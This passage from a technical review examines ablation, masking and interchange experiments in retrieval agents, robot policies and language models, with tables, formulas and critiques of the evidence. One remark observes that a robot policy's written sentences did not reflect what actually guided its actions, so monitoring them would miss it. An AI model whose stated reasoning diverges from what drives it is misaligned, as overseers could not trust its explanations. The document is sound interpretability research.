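| Only irrelevant passages | 28.4% | 45.3% | −20.5 | 0.345 |
| Only supporting passages | 62.5% | 14.2% | 60.2 | 0.448 |
| All newly retrieved passages (CIPO) | 55.2% | 10.6% | 66.7 | 0.456 |

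Evidence selectivity is higher when an agent depends more on supporting evidence than on irrelevant evidence. The paper defines it only in words, and it isn't the difference between the two percentages, which would be 44.6 for CIPO. Hiding random spans gave a selectivity close to zero, so the choice of hidden text affects which evidence the agent learns to use.

The random control did better on F1 than its selectivity suggests. An agent trained only on the answer reward scored 0.336. Adding the random-span reward raised F1 by 0.046, while CIPO raised it by 0.120. The random-span reward therefore achieved more than a third of CIPO's gain, even though the text it masked had no particular connection to the evidence. Perhaps any reward for depending on earlier text helps somewhat, since a random span may include the question or a useful passage.

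Dependence on evidence also isn't always good. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model on $s$ alone, without rewarding correct answers, its use of supporting evidence rose from 18.6% to 43.8%, but its use of irrelevant evidence rose from 12.4% to 31.7%. Adding the answer reward reduced its use of irrelevant evidence to 10.6%.

Each row of the table describes a separately trained agent, so the control tests whether CIPO's reward has to target the retrieved passages. It doesn't measure how much any one trained agent relies on those passages.

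### Editing a robot's past

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both matched stretches and donors on trained robot policies. The policy's memory is its recent video, which on two of the benchmarks is up to 60 seconds from one camera at two frames per second. A language model reads this video and writes a sentence describing what the robot should be doing now, and the internal vectors of that sentence guide the robot's movements. The sentence makes it easy to see how an edit changes the policy's decision.

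At chosen moments, Yin and colleagues edited only the past video and generated the policy's output again, keeping the network, the instruction, the current observation and the robot's state fixed.

In one task, the robot puts identical lids on three coloured blocks and then has to uncover them in the order red, green, blue. The policy chose the wrong lid when the researchers masked the frames that showed where the red block went, but its choice didn't change when they masked irrelevant frames. The policy could have found the red block by elimination if the video still showed the robot covering the other two, but it evidently didn't.

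They then replaced the frames in which the red block was covered with frames from another episode. When the red block went under a different lid in those frames, the policy chose that lid. When it went under the same lid, the policy kept its original choice, so the foreign frames alone did not disrupt it.

Other tasks gave similar results. In a colour-memory task, hiding the colour cue led the policy to choose the wrong colour, while hiding irrelevant frames had no effect. Replacing a magenta cue with a red one made the robot grasp the red block. In a task where the robot copies a demonstrated pattern, swapping in a donor demonstration that began with a move to the right made the robot move right instead of forward, while a donor with the same first move as the original had no effect.

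The most specific result comes from a task where the robot must pick up and place an object a given number of times. Masking one completed repetition changed the policy's sentence from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot did one extra pick. Masking a matched stretch without a repetition did not change the count. A general disruption from masking could have changed the count in many ways, so a drop of exactly one is good evidence that the policy was counting the unmasked repetitions.

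However, Yin and colleagues present these edits as individual cases and report no trial counts or rates for them, although their benchmark scores rest on 100 episodes per task in one benchmark and 50 in another. With three lids, a policy that guesses would pick a wrong lid two thirds of the time and the donor's lid one third of the time. It would pick the donor's lid in five out of five trials only 0.4% of the time, so even a handful of counted trials would have made the evidence much stronger.

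Rates matter even more in the colour-memory task, because the policy often fails without any masking. With its history intact, it succeeded in 71% of episodes with three colours, 58% with five and 59% with nine, so a few wrong choices after masking would be weak evidence on their own. The agreement across tasks and kinds of edit makes it unlikely that all these results are accidents, but it doesn't show how reliably the policy follows an edited history. For comparison, the robot policies given an opposite-target history went for the wrong target in all 48 episodes.

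The paper also tested changes to the history over two whole tasks. In one, the policy had to uncover blocks that had been covered about 25 seconds earlier. It succeeded with a 30-second window, which included the covering, but failed with a 15-second window. In the other, it had to press a button a set number of times, and success fell gradually as shorter windows cut off more of the completed presses. Shuffling the frames made the policy fail both tasks. Setting all the timestamps to zero didn't affect the block task but considerably lowered performance on the button task, so the policy seems to use timing to count.

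The researchers also ran the reverse test, keeping the frames with the relevant evidence in their original order and removing others. According to the paper, this never hurt performance. This supports the matched controls because it suggests that the policy could tolerate a shortened history as long as the evidence was there.

### When edited frames contradict the rest

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that none of these edited histories occurred in training. Inserting a donor clip combines two different episodes, and the result may be impossible. For example, a block may jump across the table where the clips join, or the donor clip may show a block in a colour that isn't among those now in front of the robot.

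A same-content donor doesn't fully control for the effect of splicing. It creates the same kind of join as a different-content donor, but it shows the red block where the rest of the history does. A different-content donor may contradict the frames before or after it. If the policy fails only with the different-content donor, the cause could be the new content or the contradiction.

The result is therefore much easier to interpret when the robot follows the donor's content than when it fails. A contradiction might make the robot hesitate or choose at random, but it wouldn't normally make the robot choose the donor's lid every time. If the robot does neither task, the experimenter can't tell whether it detected the contradiction, gave weight to both sources or broke down. The identical lids in the block task help because the current view doesn't show which block is under which lid.

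Donor clips can also differ in more than the intended fact. A clip in which the red block goes under the left lid probably shows the arm moving left. If the policy follows the donor, it could be responding to the arm's path rather than to the block. Using several donors in which the arm moves differently but the block ends up in the same place would help separate the two.

### Do robots read their instructions?

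Researchers have applied similar tests to instructions in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot policies that receive camera images and a written command. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success remained largely unchanged on the Object suite, where the robot has to pick up a named item.

To test more directly whether such policies follow instructions, Fei and colleagues also changed the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the original item. The robot was still carrying out a task competently, which rules out a general breakdown. Fei and colleagues conclude that such policies tend to ignore language completely.

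*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found similar behaviour in a robot told to pick up salad dressing, which followed nearly the same path when a meaningless string of letters replaced the command. The robot also reached for the dressing after the researchers had removed it from the scene, so it wasn't checking the current picture carefully either. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training datasets for such policies, which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. This repetition may help explain why the policies learn to ignore instructions.

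Policies do not always ignore language, however. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97.1% to 81.5% when the instructions were reworded, which would be odd if language never mattered. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that whether a policy relies on the instruction depends on what else identifies the task. In the Goal suite, one scene allows ten tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of items, so the layout is enough to identify it.

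Xie and Alanwar kept each starting scene fixed, gave the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with another policy, π0.5.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: did the newly instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Object: did the newly instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
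| Object: did the scene's original task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object: success with an unreadable instruction | 97–100% | 62–72% |

On Goal, the new instruction redirected both policies almost every time, and a paraphrase of it worked about equally well. The paraphrase is a same-content control because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. When the researchers replaced the instruction with gibberish or removed it, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in only 10% to 13% of episodes. It defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it, and its successes came when that was the instructed task.

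The same edit therefore ruined performance in one suite and had almost no effect in another. This makes the null result on Object more convincing, because blanking the instruction clearly changes what the policy does when it depends on the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a version of π0, an earlier policy. When every instruction was replaced by a generic command such as "do something", the policy succeeded in 96.2% of Object episodes and 5.4% of Goal episodes.

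Fei and colleagues write that performance in the original blank-instruction test fell significantly only on the suite of long tasks, while Xie and Alanwar read the results as showing a large loss on Goal too. The later experiments support Xie and Alanwar's reading.

π0.5 behaved differently on Object when the instruction and the layout disagreed. It did the new task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. Scoring only the new task would have made this look like a policy that mostly ignores instructions, but one that did so would have completed the original task far more often. The 42% doesn't come only from the contradiction, because the policy also failed in 28% to 38% of episodes when the instruction was unreadable and named no rival task.

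A policy does not always use a cue that reliably identifies its task. Xie and Alanwar trained one policy on Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every picture, using a different colour for each task, and a control policy without the squares. When the instruction and the square disagreed, the policy trained with squares followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. They attribute this to the policy having learned to use language before this training, so that it could fit the demonstrations using the instruction alone.

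## What does ablation leave unknown about the mechanism?

A good masking experiment can show that a robot's choice of lid depends on the frames in which it covered the red block. It does not show where the network stores the information from those frames, what it computes from that information, or what path the result takes to the arm. Researchers often draw conclusions about these points too, but a drop in the score after masking is much weaker evidence for them.

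### Are RATE's memory tokens dedicated storage?

Cherepanov and colleagues conclude from their noise test that RATE's memory tokens act as dedicated storage for task-relevant information, while the transformer's layers encode general behaviour. In that test, an agent with noise in its memory tokens still walked to the junction but took the correct turn only half the time.

At least three explanations fit this result. The tokens may carry the cue. The cue may be stored elsewhere, such as in cached hidden states, and the noise may disrupt the network's use of it. Or the turn may require memory tokens that match the rest of the episode, so that any mismatched memory would disrupt it. A success rate of 50% doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because any agent without a usable cue gets it, whether it turns at random or always turns the same way. An ordinary Decision Transformer also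 scores 50% once the cue has left its window, and Cherepanov and colleagues found that a slight bias makes it take the same turn every time.

Swapping memories would separate the explanations. The experimenter lets the agent start an episode with the goal on the left, then replaces its memory tokens with those from an episode with the goal on the right. As a control, the experimenter repeats the swap with tokens from another episode with the goal on the left.

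| Explanation | Noise | Right-cue memory swapped in | Left-cue memory swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokens carry the cue | Turn unrelated to the cue | Turns right | Turns left |
| The cue is elsewhere, and noise disrupts its use | Turn unrelated to the cue | Turns left | Turns left |
| Any foreign memory disrupts the turn | Turn unrelated to the cue | Turn unrelated to the cue | Turn unrelated to the cue |

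Memories have to be swapped in both directions. An agent that always turns right would seem to follow the right-cue memory in every left-cue episode, but it would still turn right when given a left-cue memory in a right-cue episode.

If the tested model had its cache turned off, its architecture already rules out the second explanation, because the cue had no other route to the last segment.

The evidence that the tokens are "dedicated" is weaker. They might also record something else, such as how far the agent has walked. In this version of the maze, every observation includes a flag that switches on one step before the junction, so the agent could walk the corridor correctly without memory. The fact that it kept walking normally with noise in its memory therefore doesn't rule out that the tokens also record distance.

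The contrast with "general behaviour" is also too simple, since the layers have to write the cue into the memory tokens during the first segment and read it during the last. Because the noise replaced all the memory tokens at once, the test can't show whether the cue is stored in one token or spread over several. Swapping one token at a time would begin to answer that question.

### How detailed a model can one ablation support?

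*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise way to describe what an ablation leaves unknown. It defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated system such as a neural network. Each variable in the simple model stands for a group of variables in the network, and the simplification is faithful if changing a variable in the simple model has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

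Two variables are enough to describe behaviour alone, because the input causes the output. An ablation adds a third, a switch $Z$ that is 1 when the experimenter has ablated the component and 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be the cue and $Y$ the turn, and suppose that the agent always turns right when noise replaces its memory. RATE's noise test then fits this model:

$$Y=\begin{cases}X & \text{if } Z=0,\\ \text{right} & \text{if } Z=1.\end{cases}$$

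In this model, $Z$ indicates only whether the experimenter interfered, and no variable represents the content of the memory. As Geiger and colleagues put it, ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, but they don't characterise how the model uses it.

A swap, which they call an interchange intervention, can support a model in which the cue sets the memory $M$ and the memory sets the turn:

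$$X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y.$$

Here $M$ has its own values, left and right. Under this model, setting $M$ to "right" should produce a right turn whatever cue the agent saw. This prediction can be tested on the network and may turn out to be false.

Swaps also show how much of the cue's influence passes through the memory tokens. Let $f(x,m)$ be the probability of a right turn when the agent saw cue $x$ and its memory comes from an episode with cue $m$. The total effect of changing the cue from left to right, and the indirect effect through memory, are

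$$\text{total}=f(R,R)-f(L,L),\qquad \text{indirect}=f(R,R)-f(R,L).$$

For an agent that always turns correctly, the total effect is 1. If a left-cue memory makes the agent turn left every time, $f(R,L)=0$ and the indirect effect is also 1, so the memory tokens carry all of the cue's influence. If the agent still turns right in 30% of these episodes, the indirect effect is 0.7, and some of the cue's influence must bypass the memory tokens.

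Even a swap that redirects the agent every time doesn't show how the agent computes its turn. One agent might store "the sign pointed left" and work out what to do when it reaches the junction. Another might decide at the first step and store "turn left when the flag comes on". The same swap redirects both agents, because in an ordinary T-Maze the cue and the plan always agree. An experimenter could tell the two apart in a maze where the cue is a colour and the coloured goals sometimes change sides after the agent has seen the cue. An agent that stored only a direction would go to the wrong goal whenever the goals changed sides.

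### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with lesion studies, in which they infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this reasoning in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 used in early Apple computers and Atari consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

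Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred affected only one or two of the games. The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and a game fails if it uses a circuit that the experimenter has broken. A researcher who didn't know the chip might call some of the last group "Donkey Kong transistors", although nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong.

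Mislabeling is less of a risk with input tokens, because the experimenter can see what they show. Nobody knows beforehand what a memory token or an attention head contains, so naming it after the task that fails without it may be no better than calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablating RATE's memory tokens shows that the turn needs them, but calling them "the cue store" is a hypothesis about the mechanism.

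### Components that make up for a loss

The lesion argument also assumes that the rest of the network works as before. Researchers who study the internals of language models have found that removing one component often changes what others contribute, in ways that partly preserve the behaviour. They call this self-repair. It differs from having a second copy of the cue among the input tokens, because the input stays the same and the change happens inside the network.

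McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it by measuring each layer's importance in two ways. They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt.

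For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the same answer. Some later feedforward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues point out that the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious cause of the model's backups, so their presence needs another explanation.

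Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed up with a broader study in 2024. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to neurons that counteract an earlier component, and whose counteracting effect weakens when that component is removed. They attributed another part to normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vector to a standard size.

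Normalisation can make it look as if other components are compensating for an ablated one, even when their outputs haven't changed. Suppose one component contributes a vector of length 3, and all the others together contribute a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5. Removing the first component reduces the length to 4, so after normalisation the remaining contributions are 25% larger than they were with it present.

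### Finding the backups

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that identifies which of two people receives an object. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is normally 2.57 on its internal scale, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. That result alone understates the heads' importance, because removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier research does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

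Ablating single heads can't reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in every measurement made on that component in the intact network, including its activation and the effect of removing it. Their method therefore removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the primary heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows:

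$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the primaries}-\text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}.$$

The table shows how well different rankings picked out the eight known backup heads among 141 candidates. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
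|---|---|
| Effect of removing them from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Effect of removing them after the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth from the first effect to the second | 0.941 |

Less than half of the improvement comes from removing the primary heads first. The rest comes from subtracting the original effect, which excludes heads that already mattered before the removal.

An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. The average precision, which is high only if the top of the list is mostly correct, was 0.557. The labels also favour the method somewhat. Ranking heads by the change in their direct push toward the right name, which is close to how researchers first identified these backups, reached 0.971.

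Two further checks are more persuasive. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the primary heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing the 16 best matches instead of the primary heads gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so damage of the same size doesn't expose the backups. When the researchers removed the primary heads but froze the selected heads at their normal outputs, the preference for the correct name fell sharply, so changes in the selected heads had evidently been sustaining it.

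The method has to start from a known set of primary heads. For a trained policy, the experimenter would first have to find the components that normally carry the cue to the turn, and self-repair can make those components look unimportant too.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components responsible for self-repair respond to the signal all the time, and that an ablation only changes how much of it they receive. They dispute the idea that these components are backups that switch on when something breaks.

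To test this, they place every replacement value on one scale. Suppose a component has the value $a$ in the present case and would have the value $a'$ in a matched case with the opposite answer. With $c=(a+a')/2$ as the midpoint, replacing the component's value with $v$ gives it a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(c-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The intact value has a dose of +1, the value from the opposite case has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0 and carries no information about the answer. The table compares the doses the usual methods give in the toy T-Maze memory, both when the policy stores the left and right cues as +1 and −1 and when it stores them as 3 and 1.

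| Replacement | Cues stored as +1 and −1 | Cues stored as 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 for left cues, +2 for right cues |
| Average, half the cues left | 0 | 0 |
| Average, 80% of the cues left | +0.6 for left cues, −0.6 for right cues | +0.6 for left cues, −0.6 for right cues |
| Memory with the opposite cue | −1 | −1 |

Setting the memory to zero is neutral for the first way of storing the cue. For the second, it doubles the correct signal in right-cue episodes and produces a strong false signal in left-cue episodes. The size of the change depends on the episode's data, even though the experimenter does the same thing every time and may think of it as removing the memory.

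Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units, further along in the network, contributed to the correct answer at each dose. They propose that the contribution of a unit $r$ follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes regardless of the signal and the gain $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. They call a unit with a positive gain a relay, because it passes the signal on, and one with a negative gain a counterweight.

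A unit that always offsets part of another component's effect can look exactly like a backup that switches on only when that component is removed. Suppose a component raises the correct answer's score by $\lambda$, and a later unit adds $0.4-0.4\lambda$. In the intact network, $\lambda=1$ and the later unit adds nothing. When the component is ablated, $\lambda=0$ and the later unit adds 0.4. Someone who compares only these two states would see an inactive unit become active, although its output is the same linear function of $\lambda$ throughout.

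| Dose | Component | Later unit | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| −2 | −2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.8 |

The loss from "removing" the component ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 depending on the replacement, and no replacement gives the 1.0 that the component itself contributes. A single ablation also can't determine the line for the later unit, because a line has two unknowns. Even comparing the ablated network with the intact one doesn't show whether the unit changes gradually or switches on at some point in between. Only testing intermediate doses can show that.

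### How far the dose account reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested the account on four language models that judged whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed the dose in these neurons and measured 81 directions further along. Each direction was a neuron or a similar unit with a fixed effect on the output. They count 68 as following the law, of which 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays.

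The 68 directions are those whose gain reliably differs from zero, which shows that they respond to the signal but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from fitting a line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of the range of a direction's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well, and that the response flattens at doses beyond −1.

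They also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may not outnumber relays elsewhere in the networks. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked for it. This evidence does not establish their claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because some directions and heads did not fit and the main experiments cover only one task.

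The disagreement with Gong and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because measuring growth between two states finds the heads that matter after a removal, whether they switched on then or had been responding all along.

The dose account is a hypothesis for policies. The language-model experiments measure a single answer at a single position, whereas a policy acts repeatedly and its actions change what it sees next. An agent may therefore recover from an ablation without any internal backup, by taking a wrong step, receiving a new observation and correcting itself.

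The scale is also hard to apply to memory tokens, because it describes one number that moves between two values, and a memory token is a vector with many numbers. Random noise changes the part that distinguishes left from right, but it also moves the vector in many directions unrelated to the cue, and those changes don't count as a dose.

Blending two real memories would be a cleaner test:

$$\text{memory}(\lambda)=\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,\text{memory}_{\text{left}}+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,\text{memory}_{\text{right}}.$$

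In a left-cue episode, this runs from the intact memory at $\lambda=1$ to the opposite one at $\lambda=-1$. Cherepanov and colleagues blended RATE's memory with noise in the red-and-green-pillar game. Performance fell first in the green episodes, which was hard to explain. Blending red-pillar memories with green-pillar ones would show directly where the agent's preference changes.

The score can fail suddenly even when the network responds gradually, so the experimenter should record the action probabilities too. In the toy policy that chooses left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(10m+2)})$, the log-odds of turning left are $10m+2$, which changes linearly with $m$. But if the agent always takes the more probable turn, its behaviour doesn't change until $m$ falls below −0.2, when it switches from left to right.

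### Swapping signals inside a robot policy

Internal swaps have already revealed more than masking about how one robot policy, SimpleMemVLA, works. Tests with edited videos showed that this policy depends on particular past events. Its action head, the part of the network that produces the movements, receives the current state of the robot's joints and two vectors for each word of the sentence in which the language model describes the current step. Information from the video can reach the action head only through these vectors. One vector, the token embedding, depends only on the word itself. The other, the hidden state, also reflects what the model has read before that word.

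Yin and colleagues altered these vectors in the block-uncovering and button-pressing tasks. When they set the hidden states to zero, the policy failed. This result alone is as ambiguous as RATE's noise test, since an action head might fail just because it never received zeros in training.

The swaps are more informative. When the researchers inserted another target's hidden states, the robot went for that target. When they inserted another target's token embeddings instead, it mostly kept its original choice. Both edits put mismatched vectors into the action head, so the mismatch can't explain why only one redirected the robot. Information about the target evidently reaches the action head mainly through the hidden states.

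The sentence's wording mattered little, even though the sentence looks like an explanation of what the robot is doing. When the researchers deleted the target's name, so that the visible sentence was the same at every decision, the robot still uncovered the blocks in the correct order and pressed the button the right number of times. Anyone who monitored this policy by reading its sentences would have missed what was guiding it.

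These experiments identify part of the route information takes through the network, but not where the network stores the memory of which lid covers the red block. The hidden states belong to a sentence about the next action, so they may contain only the decision, "lift the middle lid", and not the event that led to it. Consistent with this, reusing the hidden states from just one decision earlier sharply reduced success, while reusing equally old position numbers had no effect. A lasting record of where the blocks are should not go out of date so quickly.

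Yin and colleagues built the policy so that the video could influence the action head only through the sentence's vectors. The information therefore had to pass through them, just as RATE's cue has to pass through its memory tokens when the cache is off. The swaps add evidence about which of the two vectors carries it, but they come from only two tasks, and the paper describes their results without giving success rates in its text.

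In a network without such a narrow passage, the experimenter can use path patching, which Geiger and colleagues describe as a kind of interchange intervention on connections. It changes the signal that one component sends to chosen receivers and can freeze other parts at their original values. In RATE, for example, one could give the last layer a right-cue memory while the earlier layers still receive the left-cue one. If the agent turned right, the last layer must be reading the cue directly from memory.

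### When the mechanism doesn't matter

Ablation can still show whether behaviour depends on given information. The robots that received the history of an episode with the opposite target always went for the wrong target, so their choice depended on that history, however they stored or processed it. OpenVLA-OFT kept doing the original task in the Object suite when it received a different instruction. This shows, without examining the network's internals, that changing the instruction there is a poor way to control the robot.

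Such a measurement also remains valid under self-repair, because the network's compensation is part of how the policy behaves without the input. If a camera fails and the rest of the network compensates, so that success falls by only five points, that figure correctly measures the effect of losing the camera. It is misleading only when someone treats it as the camera's contribution to normal performance.

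People who ask about mechanism often want to predict what a policy will do in a new situation. The agent that stores the cue and the agent that stores a plan behave identically until the goals change sides, so an experimenter could tell them apart by moving the goals, without any access to the network. Knowledge of the internals is much more useful when the situation is too dangerous or rare to test, or when an engineer wants to change one part of the network and needs to know what else depends on it.
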